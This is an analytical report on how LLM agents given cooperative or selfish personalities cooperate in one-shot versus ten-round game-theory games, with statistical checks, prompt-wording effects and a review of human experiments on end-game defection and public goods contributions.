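The same method could compare 50 one-shot runs with 20 ten-round runs, but it requires the result of each run. The rougher check below uses the published averages and is this report's calculation, not the team's.

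Each run has a score x of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two agents cooperated. For these values, x² is never larger than x. If the average score is m, the variance is the average of x² minus m², so it cannot exceed m − m², or m(1 − m). It reaches this limit only if both agents always make the same move. The standard error of the difference between two averages is then at most

√[m₁(1 − m₁)/n₁ + m₂(1 − m₂)/n₂],

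where n₁ = 50 and n₂ = 20. The table applies this to four published comparisons, all with English messages.

| Model, game and pair | One round | Round 10 | Highest standard error | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Snowdrift, mixed | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.117 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.109 | −1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.114 | +4.2 |
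| Claude Haiku 4.5, Stag Hunt, selfish | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.115 | +4.0 |

Researchers usually treat a difference of about two standard errors as significant, because chance alone would produce a larger one only about 5% of the time. GPT-4o's fall is significant by this standard, but DeepSeek's is not. The evidence for both of Haiku's increases is much stronger than the evidence for either fall.

The check is deliberately conservative. In many mixed pairs one agent cooperates and the other defects, so the run scores exactly 0.5 and the scores vary less than the formula allows. For two of GPT-4o's one-shot rates with mixed pairs, the team's confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.04, while the formula gives 0.10. So GPT-4o's fall in Snowdrift is probably more than 2.5 standard errors. DeepSeek's fall is about 1.8 standard errors, using standard errors inferred from the team's intervals,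 which is still short of two.

Picking out individual comparisons is also a problem because the experiments allow 384 of them. Chance produces a difference of 2.5 standard errors about once in 80 comparisons, so up to five of the 384 could reach that size even if repetition had no effect. A difference would need to be about 3.8 standard errors to keep the risk of even one false alarm at 5%. Haiku's two increases are that large, but the two falls are not.

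The general claim about GPT-4o, however, covers 64 combinations of game, message condition and kind of pair, with 3,200 one-shot games and 1,280 ten-round games. A single test on all of them could detect an average fall as small as 0.05, which would be about three standard errors even on the conservative formula. The team has the data to run this test, which would be far more informative than comparing any single pair of rates.

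### Rates that cannot fall

The one-shot cooperation rate also limits what the comparison can measure. GPT-4o's selfish pairs have a rate of 0 in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without messages, so their rate cannot fall, however strongly repetition discourages cooperation. Statisticians call this a floor effect. Cooperative pairs that already cooperate every time show the opposite, a ceiling effect, because their rate cannot rise.

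A cooperation rate that starts at 0 cannot fall, so its staying at 0 is not evidence that repetition is harmless. Counting how many rates rose and how many fell can mislead for the same reason. With Mistral Large's selfish pairs, for example, nearly any change would be a rise. The two rates that rose sharply for Haiku also started near 0 and had little room to fall, although this does not explain why the increases were so large.

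Some losses also look small because cooperation starts near zero. If GPT-4o's selfish pairs with English messages went from 0.14 to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they would lose all of their cooperation, yet the fall would be only half the size of the one in Snowdrift. The most informative comparisons start near the middle, where cooperation can rise or fall substantially. GPT-4o's mixed pairs often start there, which is one reason its falls are easier to see in those pairs.

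### How much the wording of a prompt can change

Even a difference too large to be due to chance may depend on how the prompt is written. Ye, Cao and colleagues (May 2026) tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, using a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They ran each condition 30 times with four models and changed one part of the prompt at a time.

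The first part was the personality, which was always that of a strategic player that wanted to maximise its payoff, but was described in plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. The second was the wording of the game, which used standard terms, moral terms such as "exploit", or the language of risk. The third was the format of the history, which was a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

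*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an October follow-up, repeated the analysis with corrections for multiple tests. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions of the same part when two copies of a model played each other.

| Part of the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
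|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Game wording | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (not significant) | 8.8 |
| History format | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the prompt described them in prose and 23.0% when it used a bulleted list. This 75-point gap is more than twice GPT-4o's 29-point fall in Snowdrift. The scoring method may have added to some of the differences, because the program recorded a defection if it could not read a model's answer after one retry. A format that produced more unreadable answers would therefore have lowered the recorded cooperation rate. Ye and colleagues logged these failures, so they can be checked.

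The format often had a larger effect when a model played another agent than when it played a simple program. Switching from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four simple programs, including tit-for-tat and one that always defects, and by 75.2 points against a copy of itself. The effect also grew for Haiku and Gemini, but it shrank by 8.8 points for DeepSeek. If a wording makes both agents slightly less cooperative, each also responds to the other's defections, so a small initial difference can grow large over several rounds.

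This matters for comparisons with one-shot games, which have no later rounds for such a difference to grow. Buscemi and colleagues kept the wording of each game fixed, so a change in wording did not cause the gap between their one-shot and final-round cooperation rates. But the size of the gap, and perhaps its direction, could depend on the wording they chose.

The two studies are not directly comparable because Ye and colleagues averaged cooperation over all ten rounds, did not run one-shot games and gave every agent a strategic personality. Their results therefore cannot show whether GPT-4o's cooperation in Snowdrift would still fall with a rewritten prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model version that appears in both studies. It had the largest response to personality format and the largest published changes between a single round and round 10. Its increases pass the statistical check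 above, but the other team measured them with only one wording of each game.

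## How a selfish partner lowers a cooperative agent's cooperation

Mixed pairs have a reason to cooperate less by round 10, however the prompt is worded. The cooperative agent starts with no information about its partner, but by the last round it has observed up to nine defections.

### The arithmetic of a mixed pair

If the cooperative agent in a mixed pair cooperates at a rate c and the selfish agent at a rate s, the pair's cooperation rate is (c + s)/2. In a single round where only the cooperative agent cooperates, the pair's rate is 0.5. If the cooperative agent responds by defecting in later rounds, the rate in those rounds drops to 0, even though the selfish agent hasn't changed its behavior.

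The published cooperation rate for mixed pairs averages the cooperative and selfish agents' rates, so a change in only the cooperative agents' rate appears half as large in the average. In Snowdrift, the average for GPT-4o's mixed pairs fell by 0.29, from 0.51 to 0.22. If the selfish agents were equally uncooperative in both settings, the cooperative agents' own rate fell by 0.58.

With messages, an agent can learn about its partner before the first move. Buscemi and colleagues tested this in one-shot Stag Hunt with agents instructed to communicate in decimal numbers. In 18 of the 50 runs that paired a cooperative GPT-4o agent with a selfish one, the cooperative agent sent a row of 4s, the reward for hunting the stag together, and the selfish agent replied with a row of 3s, the reward for defecting against a cooperator. The cooperative agent then defected in nine of those 18 runs. Some cooperative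 agents therefore defect in the first round, which lowers the one-shot cooperation rate and leaves less room for cooperation to fall in later rounds.

### Tit-for-tat and a more forgiving rule

Suppose the cooperative agent plays tit-for-tat in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and its partner always defects. The pair's cooperation rate is 0.5 in round 1 and 0 in every later round, because tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds, the tit-for-tat player earns 9 points and the defector 14. If the cooperative agent had cooperated in every round, it would have earned 0 points and its partner 50. Grim trigger produces the same moves here, since the two rules differ only when a partner cooperates after defecting, and this partner never cooperates.

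If the agent instead forgives one defection in three, a rule game theorists call generous tit-for-tat, it cooperates with probability 1/3 from round 2 onwards, so the pair's expected cooperation rate is 1/6, or about 0.17. Over ten rounds, the agent cooperates four times and earns 6 points on average, while the defector earns 26. In general, if the agent forgives with probability q, the pair's expected rate from round 2 onwards is q/2.

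A forgiveness probability q of one third is also the highest that still deters a self-interested partner in a long game with these payoffs. Defecting once against a cooperator gains the partner 2 points. The forgiving player retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − q, and a partner that has gone back to cooperating then loses 3 points. The expected loss of 3(1 − q) is at least as large as the gain only if q is at most 1/3. A partner that defects because its prompt describes it as selfish may ignore this calculation, in which case forgiveness only makes defection more profitable.

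If the selfish agents never cooperated in round 10, GPT-4o's final cooperation rate of 0.22 implies q = 0.44, and its rate of 0.19 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with numerical messages implies q = 0.38. These averages can't show whether every cooperative agent forgave some of the time or some always forgave and the rest never did.

Under these rules, an agent's cooperation against a constant defector should fall in round 2 and then stay level. A slower fall requires either an agent that tolerates several defections before it withdraws cooperation or a selfish partner that sometimes cooperates.

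### One Snowdrift game, move by move

The ten-round Snowdrift game that Buscemi and colleagues print has both features. C means shovelling and D means waiting. The last row gives the moves tit-for-tat would have made against the same partner.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agent | C | C | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | D |
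| Selfish agent | D | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |

The cooperative agent was much more tolerant than tit-for-tat. It cooperated in five of the eight decisions it made immediately after its partner defected. It cooperated in all of the first three but only two of the last five. Eight decisions are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern looks more like declining tolerance than a fixed chance of forgiving.

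Much of this tolerance may have been self-interest rather than forgiveness, because in Snowdrift an agent whose partner defects scores more by shovelling than by waiting. When the cooperative agent waited in rounds 6, 9 and 10, it lowered its own score by 1 point and its partner's by 5 each time. Waiting in round 6 or 9 could still have benefited the agent if it had pushed the partner into taking a turn. Round 10 was the last, so waiting then could only punish the partner or continue what the agent had done in round 9.

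This game comes from the condition with instructed decimal numbers, while the fall in the average from 0.51 to 0.22 comes from the condition with English messages. The game shows how a mixed pair can reach mutual defection, but not how often the pairs included in that average took the same path.

### Testing the explanation on five models

A record of play shows an agent's replies only to the moves its partner actually made. Pal and colleagues instead asked each model how it would play after every possible previous round. They gave the models no personality and labelled the options L and R. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

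| Model | First round | Both had cooperated | Only the partner had defected | Only the model had defected | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

Every model kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, and all but Llama always defected after a partner exploited them. They differed most after mutual defection, when Claude and GPT-5 always tried cooperating again and GPT-4o never did.

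From these answers, we can calculate how each model would fare against a partner that always defects. For example, if Llama cooperates with probability x in one round, it cooperates in the next with probability 0.26x + 0.56(1 − x). Starting from x = 1, this probability settles at about 0.43. The next table gives the resulting rates for the pair.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
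|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

All five pairs would have a lower cooperation rate in round 10 than in round 1, as the explanation predicts. For Claude and GPT-5, however, the fall depends on the length of the game. Each would defect after being exploited and cooperate again after the resulting mutual defection. They would therefore cooperate in every odd round, so a nine-round game would show no fall from the first round to the last.

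Pal and colleagues also asked the models for a move after each possible combination of outcomes in the previous two rounds. Based on those answers, Claude would cooperate against a constant defector in rounds 1, 4, 7 and 10, so its pair would finish with a cooperation rate of 0.50. Llama would also cooperate in round 10. Only GPT-4o and Gemini would have stopped cooperating altogether. The explanation is therefore best supported for GPT-4o, since Buscemi and colleagues describe its mixed pairs as generally cooperating less. GPT-4o also never cooperated straight after being exploited when Pal and colleagues changed the payoffs or the chance of the game ending.

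GPT-4o's unforgiving rule came from prompts without a personality, though, and adding a sentence that encourages cooperation can change it. With each of the four such sentences Pal and colleagues tried, GPT-4o cooperated in the first round and always cooperated after mutual defection, but its response to exploitation varied widely.

| Sentence added to GPT-4o's prompt | Cooperated after being exploited, out of 50 | Pair's rate in round 10 against a constant defector |
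|---|---|---|
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | 50 | 0.50 |
| "Be a saint." | 50 | 0.50 |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | 26 | 0.34 |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | 3 | 0.12 |

The last column again follows from the models' answers. Two of the sentences would prevent any fall in cooperation, and "Think about fair outcomes" would produce a large one. Buscemi and colleagues' sentence, "You are cooperative", was not among the four. The final rates of 0.22 and 0.19 are within this range, so they are consistent with a cooperative agent that responds to defection. However, the range is too wide for this to be a demanding test.

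The explanation also depends on the selfish agent continuing to defect, which it does not always do. Each of Pal and colleagues' four competitive sentences made Claude defect in every case, and three of them did the same to GPT-4o. But when the prompt told GPT-5 or Llama to maximise its own points, the model always cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation. Either model would therefore cooperate throughout with a cooperative partner, so a mixed pair's cooperation rate need not fall.

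The best evidence from Buscemi and colleagues' games that a selfish partner lowers a cooperative agent's cooperation is the contrast with cooperative pairs. A cooperative GPT-4o agent had the same instructions, number of rounds and announced ending whichever partner it faced. With a cooperative partner, it cooperated in round 10 of every run, so ten rounds with a known ending were not enough to make it defect. A more direct test would keep the instruction "You are cooperative" but replace the partner with a program that always defects or one that always cooperates.

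### Earlier models facing scripted partners

Earlier tests of this kind used older models without assigned personalities. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They repeated each game 100 times and showed the models the ten most recent rounds. The programs ignored the model's moves, so any change in its cooperation across opponents was a response to how often they defected.

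All three models cooperated more with more cooperative opponents. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40% of the time, but its cooperation rose sharply as the opponent's rate went from 60% to 70%. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless its opponent always cooperated. GPT-3.5 adjusted less to its opponent and still cooperated 20% to 40% of the time with opponents that mostly defected.

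Against a constant defector, Llama 2 took about five to ten rounds to settle into defection, and GPT-3.5 took much longer. A ten-round game could therefore end while such a model was still adjusting, and its final cooperation rate would understate the eventual drop. When Llama 2 was given the full history, its cooperation began to recover soon after it had reached steady defection, and after round 50 it cooperated fully with a partner that had never cooperated. Fontana and colleagues suggest that it was biased toward positive-sounding options and had trouble using long prompts.

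In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even though the partner cooperated for the rest of the game. According to Pal and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 did resume cooperation when the prompt warned that the other player could make mistakes. Its response therefore depended on whether it had a reason to treat the defection as an accident, not only on the defection itself.

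### When both agents are selfish

Cooperation fell among GPT-4o's selfish pairs in Harmony, where it started at 0.97 with English messages. These pairs have no cooperative agent for a selfish partner to discourage, so the fall needs another explanation.

Rare defections could spread if each agent responds to the other's. Suppose both agents play grim trigger, but each also has a 3% chance of defecting in any round for no reason. The chance that neither has defected in the first nine rounds is 0.97¹⁸, or about 0.58, and the expected cooperation rate in round 10 is about 0.56. In Harmony, however, both agents would lower their own payoffs by retaliating.

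Two other explanations concern the text of the prompt. A record of mutual defection matches the selfish personality assigned to the model, which may lead it to play that character more consistently. Alternatively, because language models generate text by predicting what comes next, a long list of defections might make another defection likely whatever the assigned personality.

The five-model study offers some evidence against simple copying of previous moves. When the prompt contained one of the four cooperative sentences and reported that both players had just defected, the five models cooperated in all 1,000 answers. When it contained a competitive sentence and reported mutual cooperation, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini cooperated in only 36 of 600 answers. In both cases the instruction affected the answers more than the previous moves did. But those prompts contained only one past round, and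 nine identical rounds could have a stronger effect.

Copying is easier to see in the agents' messages. In one-shot Harmony, 65% of the numbers that GPT-4o agents sent under instruction were 5s, compared with 83% in the repeated game. Buscemi and colleagues note that agents may partly have been repeating their own earlier messages, which appeared in the history. In the printed Snowdrift game, the selfish agent sent the same row of 5s ten times, including in the one round when it cooperated. The cooperative agent's messages changed little while its moves shifted towards defection, so agents that copy messages need not copy moves, or vice versa.

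Experimenters could separate the two explanations by showing a selfish agent an invented history of nine rounds of mutual cooperation. The agent should cooperate if it continues patterns and defect if it follows its character. The experimenters could also randomly swap the labels of the two options in each round. An agent that copies labels would then cooperate about half the time, while one that follows its character would keep choosing the selfish action however it was labeled.

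### Results that do not fit

Cooperation in GPT-4o's mixed pairs did not fall in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the agents wrote in English. The final rate of 0.53 is 21 cooperative moves out of 40, and the 20 cooperative agents could have made at most 20 of those. Either nearly all of the cooperative agents were still cooperating with partners that mostly defected, or several selfish agents had begun to cooperate. The English prompt told each agent to be convincing, so promises may have offset what agents learned from their partners' moves. Separate rates for the two kinds of agent would show which kind changed.

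Stray defections that set off further defections, rather than a selfish partner, could explain why cooperation in Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperative pairs fell to 0.78 in Snowdrift. If each move had a 2% chance of a stray defection, cooperation between two grim-trigger agents, which defect permanently after any defection, would fall to about 0.68 by round 10. Somewhat more forgiving agents could end near 0.78.

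Haiku's selfish pairs are a bigger problem because their cooperation rose from almost nothing to 0.50 in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. Agents that cooperate only in response to cooperation would have stayed near 0. The rise could be explained if Haiku tends to cooperate after mutual defection, as Claude Sonnet 4 did without a personality, because two such agents could both return to cooperation. Sonnet 4 lost this tendency completely under all four competitive sentences, but Haiku may keep it when its prompt says "You are selfish". Asking Haiku Pal and colleagues' five questions with that sentence in the prompt would show whether it does.

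## Human experiments on repetition and the last round

Cooperation can collapse by the last round even without a selfish partner. Economists had measured this end-game effect in people for decades before researchers gave the same games to language models. Some economists had also compared last rounds with one-shot games.

### How people learn to defect before the end

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year students at the University of Bielefeld play 25 Prisoner's Dilemma games of ten rounds each. Students kept the same partner throughout a game and changed partners between games. In each round, mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs and mutual defection paid each 10. If only one player defected, the defector earned 145 and the cooperator lost 50. Players sat in separate rooms, gave their moves over an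 intercom and wrote down a reason for each move.

The students learned to cooperate first and only later learned to stop cooperating. Selten and Stoecker counted the games in which both players cooperated for at least four rounds in a row and then, once either defected, neither cooperated again. Only 5 of the 18 pairs played this way in the fifth game, but 99% did in the last five games.

Once the students had learned this pattern, they began to defect earlier. The average round in which they first intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th. The experimenters recorded round 11 for players who never intended to defect. When a partner defected first, they inferred the player's plan from the player's notes and stated expectations. The students played in separate groups of six, and by the last game the group averages ranged from 5.5 to 9.0.

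Selten and Stoecker explained the shift with a learning rule that needs no backward induction. A player whose partner defected first moves their own planned defection one round earlier with probability α. If both defected in the same round, each player moves their planned defection earlier with probability β. A player who defected first, before the tenth round, may have given up some profitable cooperation, so they move their planned defection one round later with probability γ.

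Small differences in these probabilities can decide whether cooperation survives. Selten and Stoecker calculated the outcome for a very large population that starts with no plans to defect. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, nearly all planned defections settle in the last three rounds if α is 0.355, but in the first three if α is 0.356. In a small group, the rule always leads to complete defection eventually, though this can take a very long time.

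Later results seemed to contradict the Bielefeld results. In a 1993 study by Andreoni and Miller, people played a series of ten-round games, and the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the last. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed this experiment and four others, with 340 players in all, and found that practice changes play in two ways at once.

Beginners often switch between cooperation and defection. As they settle on a threshold round at which to start defecting, they defect less often in early rounds, so first-round cooperation rises and the average first defection comes later. Players who already use a threshold gradually move it earlier. An average over all pairs combines the two changes, so it can rise or fall depending on which is faster.

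Embrey and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 20 or 30 games per player. In the eight-round games with the milder payoffs, when both players cooperated in round 1, the first defection did come earlier with practice. The most common round for it became about one round earlier for every ten games played.

### Why longer games start more cooperatively

People are often said to cooperate in long games because they can't reason backwards through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this against a simpler explanation, that a longer game makes it more worthwhile to risk cooperating.

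With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ten rounds, a grim-trigger player earns 30 points against another grim-trigger player and 9 against a constant defector. Someone who always defects earns 14 and 10 against the same two opponents. If p is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger, and the only alternative is a constant defector, the two plans are equally good when

30p + 9(1 − p) = 14p + 10(1 − p),

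which gives p = 1/17, or about 0.06. In a four-round game the same calculation gives 0.2. Extra rounds increase what a player can earn with a cooperative partner, but a defector can still exploit a grim-trigger player only once.

In the new experiment, mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. The temptation and sucker's payoffs were 87 and 5 in the hard version, and 63 and 22 in the easy one. The table gives p for each version, calculated from these payoffs, and the percentage of players who cooperated in the first and last rounds.

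| Version | Rounds | Confidence needed (p) | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 4 | 1.00 | 29.1 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Hard | 8 | 0.41 | 49.3 | 57.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Easy | 4 | 0.41 | 49.0 | 45.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| Easy | 8 | 0.19 | 79.7 | 88.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating would require the same confidence in the other player's cooperation in the hard eight-round game as in the easy four-round game. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two games overall. It should have been higher in the eight-round game if longer games increased cooperation mainly because players find backward reasoning difficult, so length seems to matter mostly because it raises the value of cooperating.

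The last-round rates in the later games are almost identical, at 3% to 4%, while the first-round rates run from about 20% to 88%.

### The reputation model

Backward induction assumes that each player is certain the other is self-interested. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* that cooperation can be rational if the players are slightly unsure about each other. In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) analyzed and then tested a version of the model with payoffs of T = 1000, R = 800, P = 350 and S = 0.

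In this version, a player who cares only about its own points thinks its partner may be a reciprocator, someone who prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. As in backward induction, the reasoning starts from the last round.

The self-interested player defects in round 10 because there is no future cooperation to preserve. A reciprocator still cooperates if the partner has cooperated so far.

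In round 9, let r be the probability that the partner is a reciprocator, and assume that the partner will cooperate in this round whichever type it is. A player who cooperates now and defects in round 10 earns R now. In round 10 it earns T from a reciprocator and P from a self-interested partner. A player who defects in round 9 earns T now and P afterwards, because even a reciprocator will then retaliate. Cooperating in round 9 is at least as good if

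R + rT + (1 − r)P ≥ T + P, or r ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This fraction equals the minimum continuation probability under grim trigger, but here the player is unsure about its partner rather than about whether another round will follow. With the payoffs used by Cooper and colleagues, r must be at least 200/650, or about 0.31.

A defection before the last round reveals that the player is self-interested, and both players then defect for the rest of the game. The earlier the defection, the more future cooperation the player loses. A self-interested player can therefore gain by imitating a reciprocator and defecting only near the end.

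A belief of 0.31 is not especially small, but a much smaller one can grow to that size during the game. If self-interested players sometimes defect early, a partner who has kept cooperating is more likely to be a reciprocator. When self-interested players cooperate with probability a in a given round, Bayes' rule raises the belief after a cooperative move from r to

r/[r + (1 − r)a].

For example, if r starts at 0.10 and a is 0.5, the belief rises to 0.18 after one cooperative move and to 0.31 after two. In the actual equilibrium, a changes from round to round, taking values that leave self-interested players indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

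The reputation model predicts that cooperation will start high, decline and disappear in the last round if all the players are in fact self-interested. It also predicts no cooperation in a one-shot game, where a reputation has no value. It therefore explains a last-round rate below the one-shot rate no better than backward induction does.

Cooper and colleagues found that people cooperated for longer than the model predicted. It predicted that cooperation would start at almost 70% and drop below 10% by round 5, but the observed rate stayed above 50% through round 9. The model captures the general decline and explains why a self-interested person might cooperate at all, but only 3 of 30 pairs played in a way that was fully consistent with it.

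### The last round against a one-shot game

The same experiment is a close human counterpart to Buscemi and colleagues' comparison. Forty people played 20 one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, each time with a new partner. Cooper and colleagues arranged the pairings so that no move could affect, even indirectly, how a later partner behaved. Another 30 people played ten one-shot games, then two ten-round games, each with a different partner.

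Those ten preliminary games gave both groups similar practice, so Cooper and colleagues compared the ten-round games with the other group's last ten one-shot games. Players cooperated 22% of the time in those one-shot games.

| Measure | First ten-round game | Second ten-round game |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 60% | 67% |
| Average of all rounds | 52% | 57% |
| Round 10 | 20% | 27% |

Repetition more than doubled cooperation in the first round and on average, but cooperation in the last round was about the same as in one-shot play. Across both games, players cooperated in 14 of 60 last-round decisions, or 23%. Even if all 60 decisions were independent, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, so last-round cooperation could still be modestly higher or lower than one-shot cooperation.

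Whether last-round cooperation falls below the one-shot rate depends on the players' experience. In their first ten one-shot games, people cooperated 38% of the time. Cooperation in round 10 of the repeated game was 15 percentage points lower, but repetition may not be the cause. People who changed partners every round showed a similar decline, from 38% to 22%, even though they had no shared history with anyone and no relationship that was about to end.

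A last-round cooperation rate should therefore be compared with the rate among one-shot players who have already made a similar number of decisions. Buscemi and colleagues' one-shot agents are more like beginners, because their prompts contained no earlier rounds.

Andreoni and Miller's experiment provides stronger evidence that last-round cooperation can fall below the one-shot rate. In the reanalysis by Embrey and colleagues, last-round cooperation fell from 14% in the first ten-round game to zero in the final one, while first-round cooperation rose from 36% to 86%. Cooper and colleagues noted that Andreoni and Miller's results resembled their own, with some cooperation in one-shot play and more in repeated games. If there was some one-shot cooperation, the last-round rate was below the one-shot rate by the end of the series, even though repetition had raised cooperation overall. However,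 the zero comes from a single game, so it is less reliable than an average over several games.

Pedro Dal Bó's 2005 experiment used shorter games of two or four rounds, with two sets of payoffs. Last-round cooperation was between 10% and 25% in the first game and between 5% and 12% in the last game. Embrey and colleagues left single-round games out of their reanalysis, so these figures don't show whether last-round cooperation was above or below the one-shot rate.

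Average cooperation in the last round can also stay level while individual players change in opposite directions. Cooper and colleagues explained one-shot cooperation by assuming that some people get extra satisfaction from cooperating, which economists call a warm glow. In their game, defecting earns 200 points more than cooperating against a cooperator and 350 more against a defector. A player whose warm glow is worth w points, with w between 200 and 350, will therefore cooperate only if the partner's chance of cooperating is at least (350 − w)/150.

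If w is 250, a player will cooperate only if the partner is at least 67% likely to cooperate. This player would defect against a stranger, since strangers cooperated only 22% of the time, but might cooperate in round 10 with a trusted partner. If w is 330, a 13% chance is enough, so the player would cooperate with a stranger but not with a partner who had defected repeatedly. Playing ten rounds could therefore raise last-round cooperation in pairs that cooperated in earlier rounds and lower it in pairs that did not. The overall result would depend on how many pairs of each kind there were.

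Cooper and colleagues classified 12.5% of the one-shot players as altruists because they cooperated in more than half of the last ten games. Few players always cooperated, which fits the idea that most altruists cooperate only when they expect the same from a partner.

### Losing the future or losing trust

A fall in cooperation in the last round has two possible causes. A player may have cooperated only to encourage cooperation in later rounds, and none remain. Or the player may be willing to cooperate with a cooperator but expect this partner to defect at the end. The moves alone don't show which cause applies, because the last round both leaves no later rounds to influence and makes people more pessimistic about their partners.

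In a 2012 experiment, Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens separated strategic from other motives for cooperating by letting players make their choice depend on whether the round was the last. Players who cooperate only if more rounds will follow are acting strategically, while those who also cooperate in the last round must have another reason, such as wanting to return a partner's cooperation. Embrey and colleagues summarise this result and that of a 2014 study by Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter as evidence that cooperation in these games is mainly strategic.

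Strategic cooperation explains a sharp fall between round 9 and round 10, but not a fall below the one-shot rate, because neither the last round nor a one-shot game has later rounds to influence. For cooperation to fall below the one-shot rate, some people who would cooperate with a stranger must refuse to cooperate with their current partner, or must have learned over the rounds not to cooperate with anyone.

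People also anticipate the end of a repeated game. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do in games with a fixed number of rounds and in games with an uncertain end. Players' predictions were generally accurate, and they expected play to develop differently in the two kinds of game. A player who expects their partner to defect late in the game has a reason to defect first, so the strategic motive to defect and the loss of trust can reinforce each other.

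### When strangers cooperate more than partners

In the Prisoner's Dilemmas run by Cooper and colleagues, people cooperated much more on average with a fixed partner than with a series of strangers. Duffy and Ochs (2008) found a similar contrast in games with an uncertain end, where a norm of cooperation emerged in fixed pairs but not among randomly matched players. But fixed partners do not cooperate more than strangers in every social dilemma.

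In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter increases the pool and divides it equally among the members, regardless of how much each person gave. For example, in a group of four, each contributed dollar might return 50 cents to every member. The group then gains a dollar, but the contributor loses 50 cents. With two players who can either contribute or not, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

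In 1988, James Andreoni compared two ways of grouping players in this game. "Partners" stayed in the same group for every round, while "strangers" joined a new group each time. The strangers contributed more, even though partners had more reason to contribute under the usual theory, because they could build reputations and respond to what particular people had done.

This is a direct example of people cooperating less when they interact repeatedly. Both arrangements give players equal practice with the rules, so the difference cannot come simply from having played more rounds. However, the result covers contributions over a series of rounds rather than only the last, so it differs from a comparison of round 10 with a one-shot game.

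Andreoni and Rachel Croson reviewed the later experiments and found mixed results. Some replicated Andreoni's finding, but others found higher contributions from partners or no clear difference. Repetition with the same people can reduce cooperation in a public goods game, but the evidence does not show that it usually does.

Public goods games might differ from two-person games partly because retaliation is less precise. A player who stops cooperating in a pair hurts only the person who defected, but a player who stops contributing in a group also hurts everyone who gave generously, and they may respond by giving less. Members of a fixed group face the consequences in the next round, while strangers move on to new groups.

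### Why contributions decline from the start

Contributions in public goods games typically fall over the rounds, whether or not the group keeps the same members. In 2010, Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter traced much of this decline to imperfect conditional cooperation. Many people contribute more when they expect others to contribute more, but they tend to give somewhat less than they expect others to give.

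A small shortfall compounds quickly. If a group starts by contributing 50% of its money and every member then gives 80% of the previous round's average, contributions fall to 40% in round 2, 32% in round 3, and below 7% by round 10. This happens even though no member is a complete free rider or pays attention to when the game will end.

Unlike the end-game effect, imperfect matching reduces cooperation from the first rounds onwards, with the largest losses early on. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas of Cooper and colleagues, cooperation stayed above 50% for nine rounds and then fell to 23%, which looks much more like a response to the approaching end of the game. Either process could produce the same last-round rate, so distinguishing them requires data from the earlier rounds.

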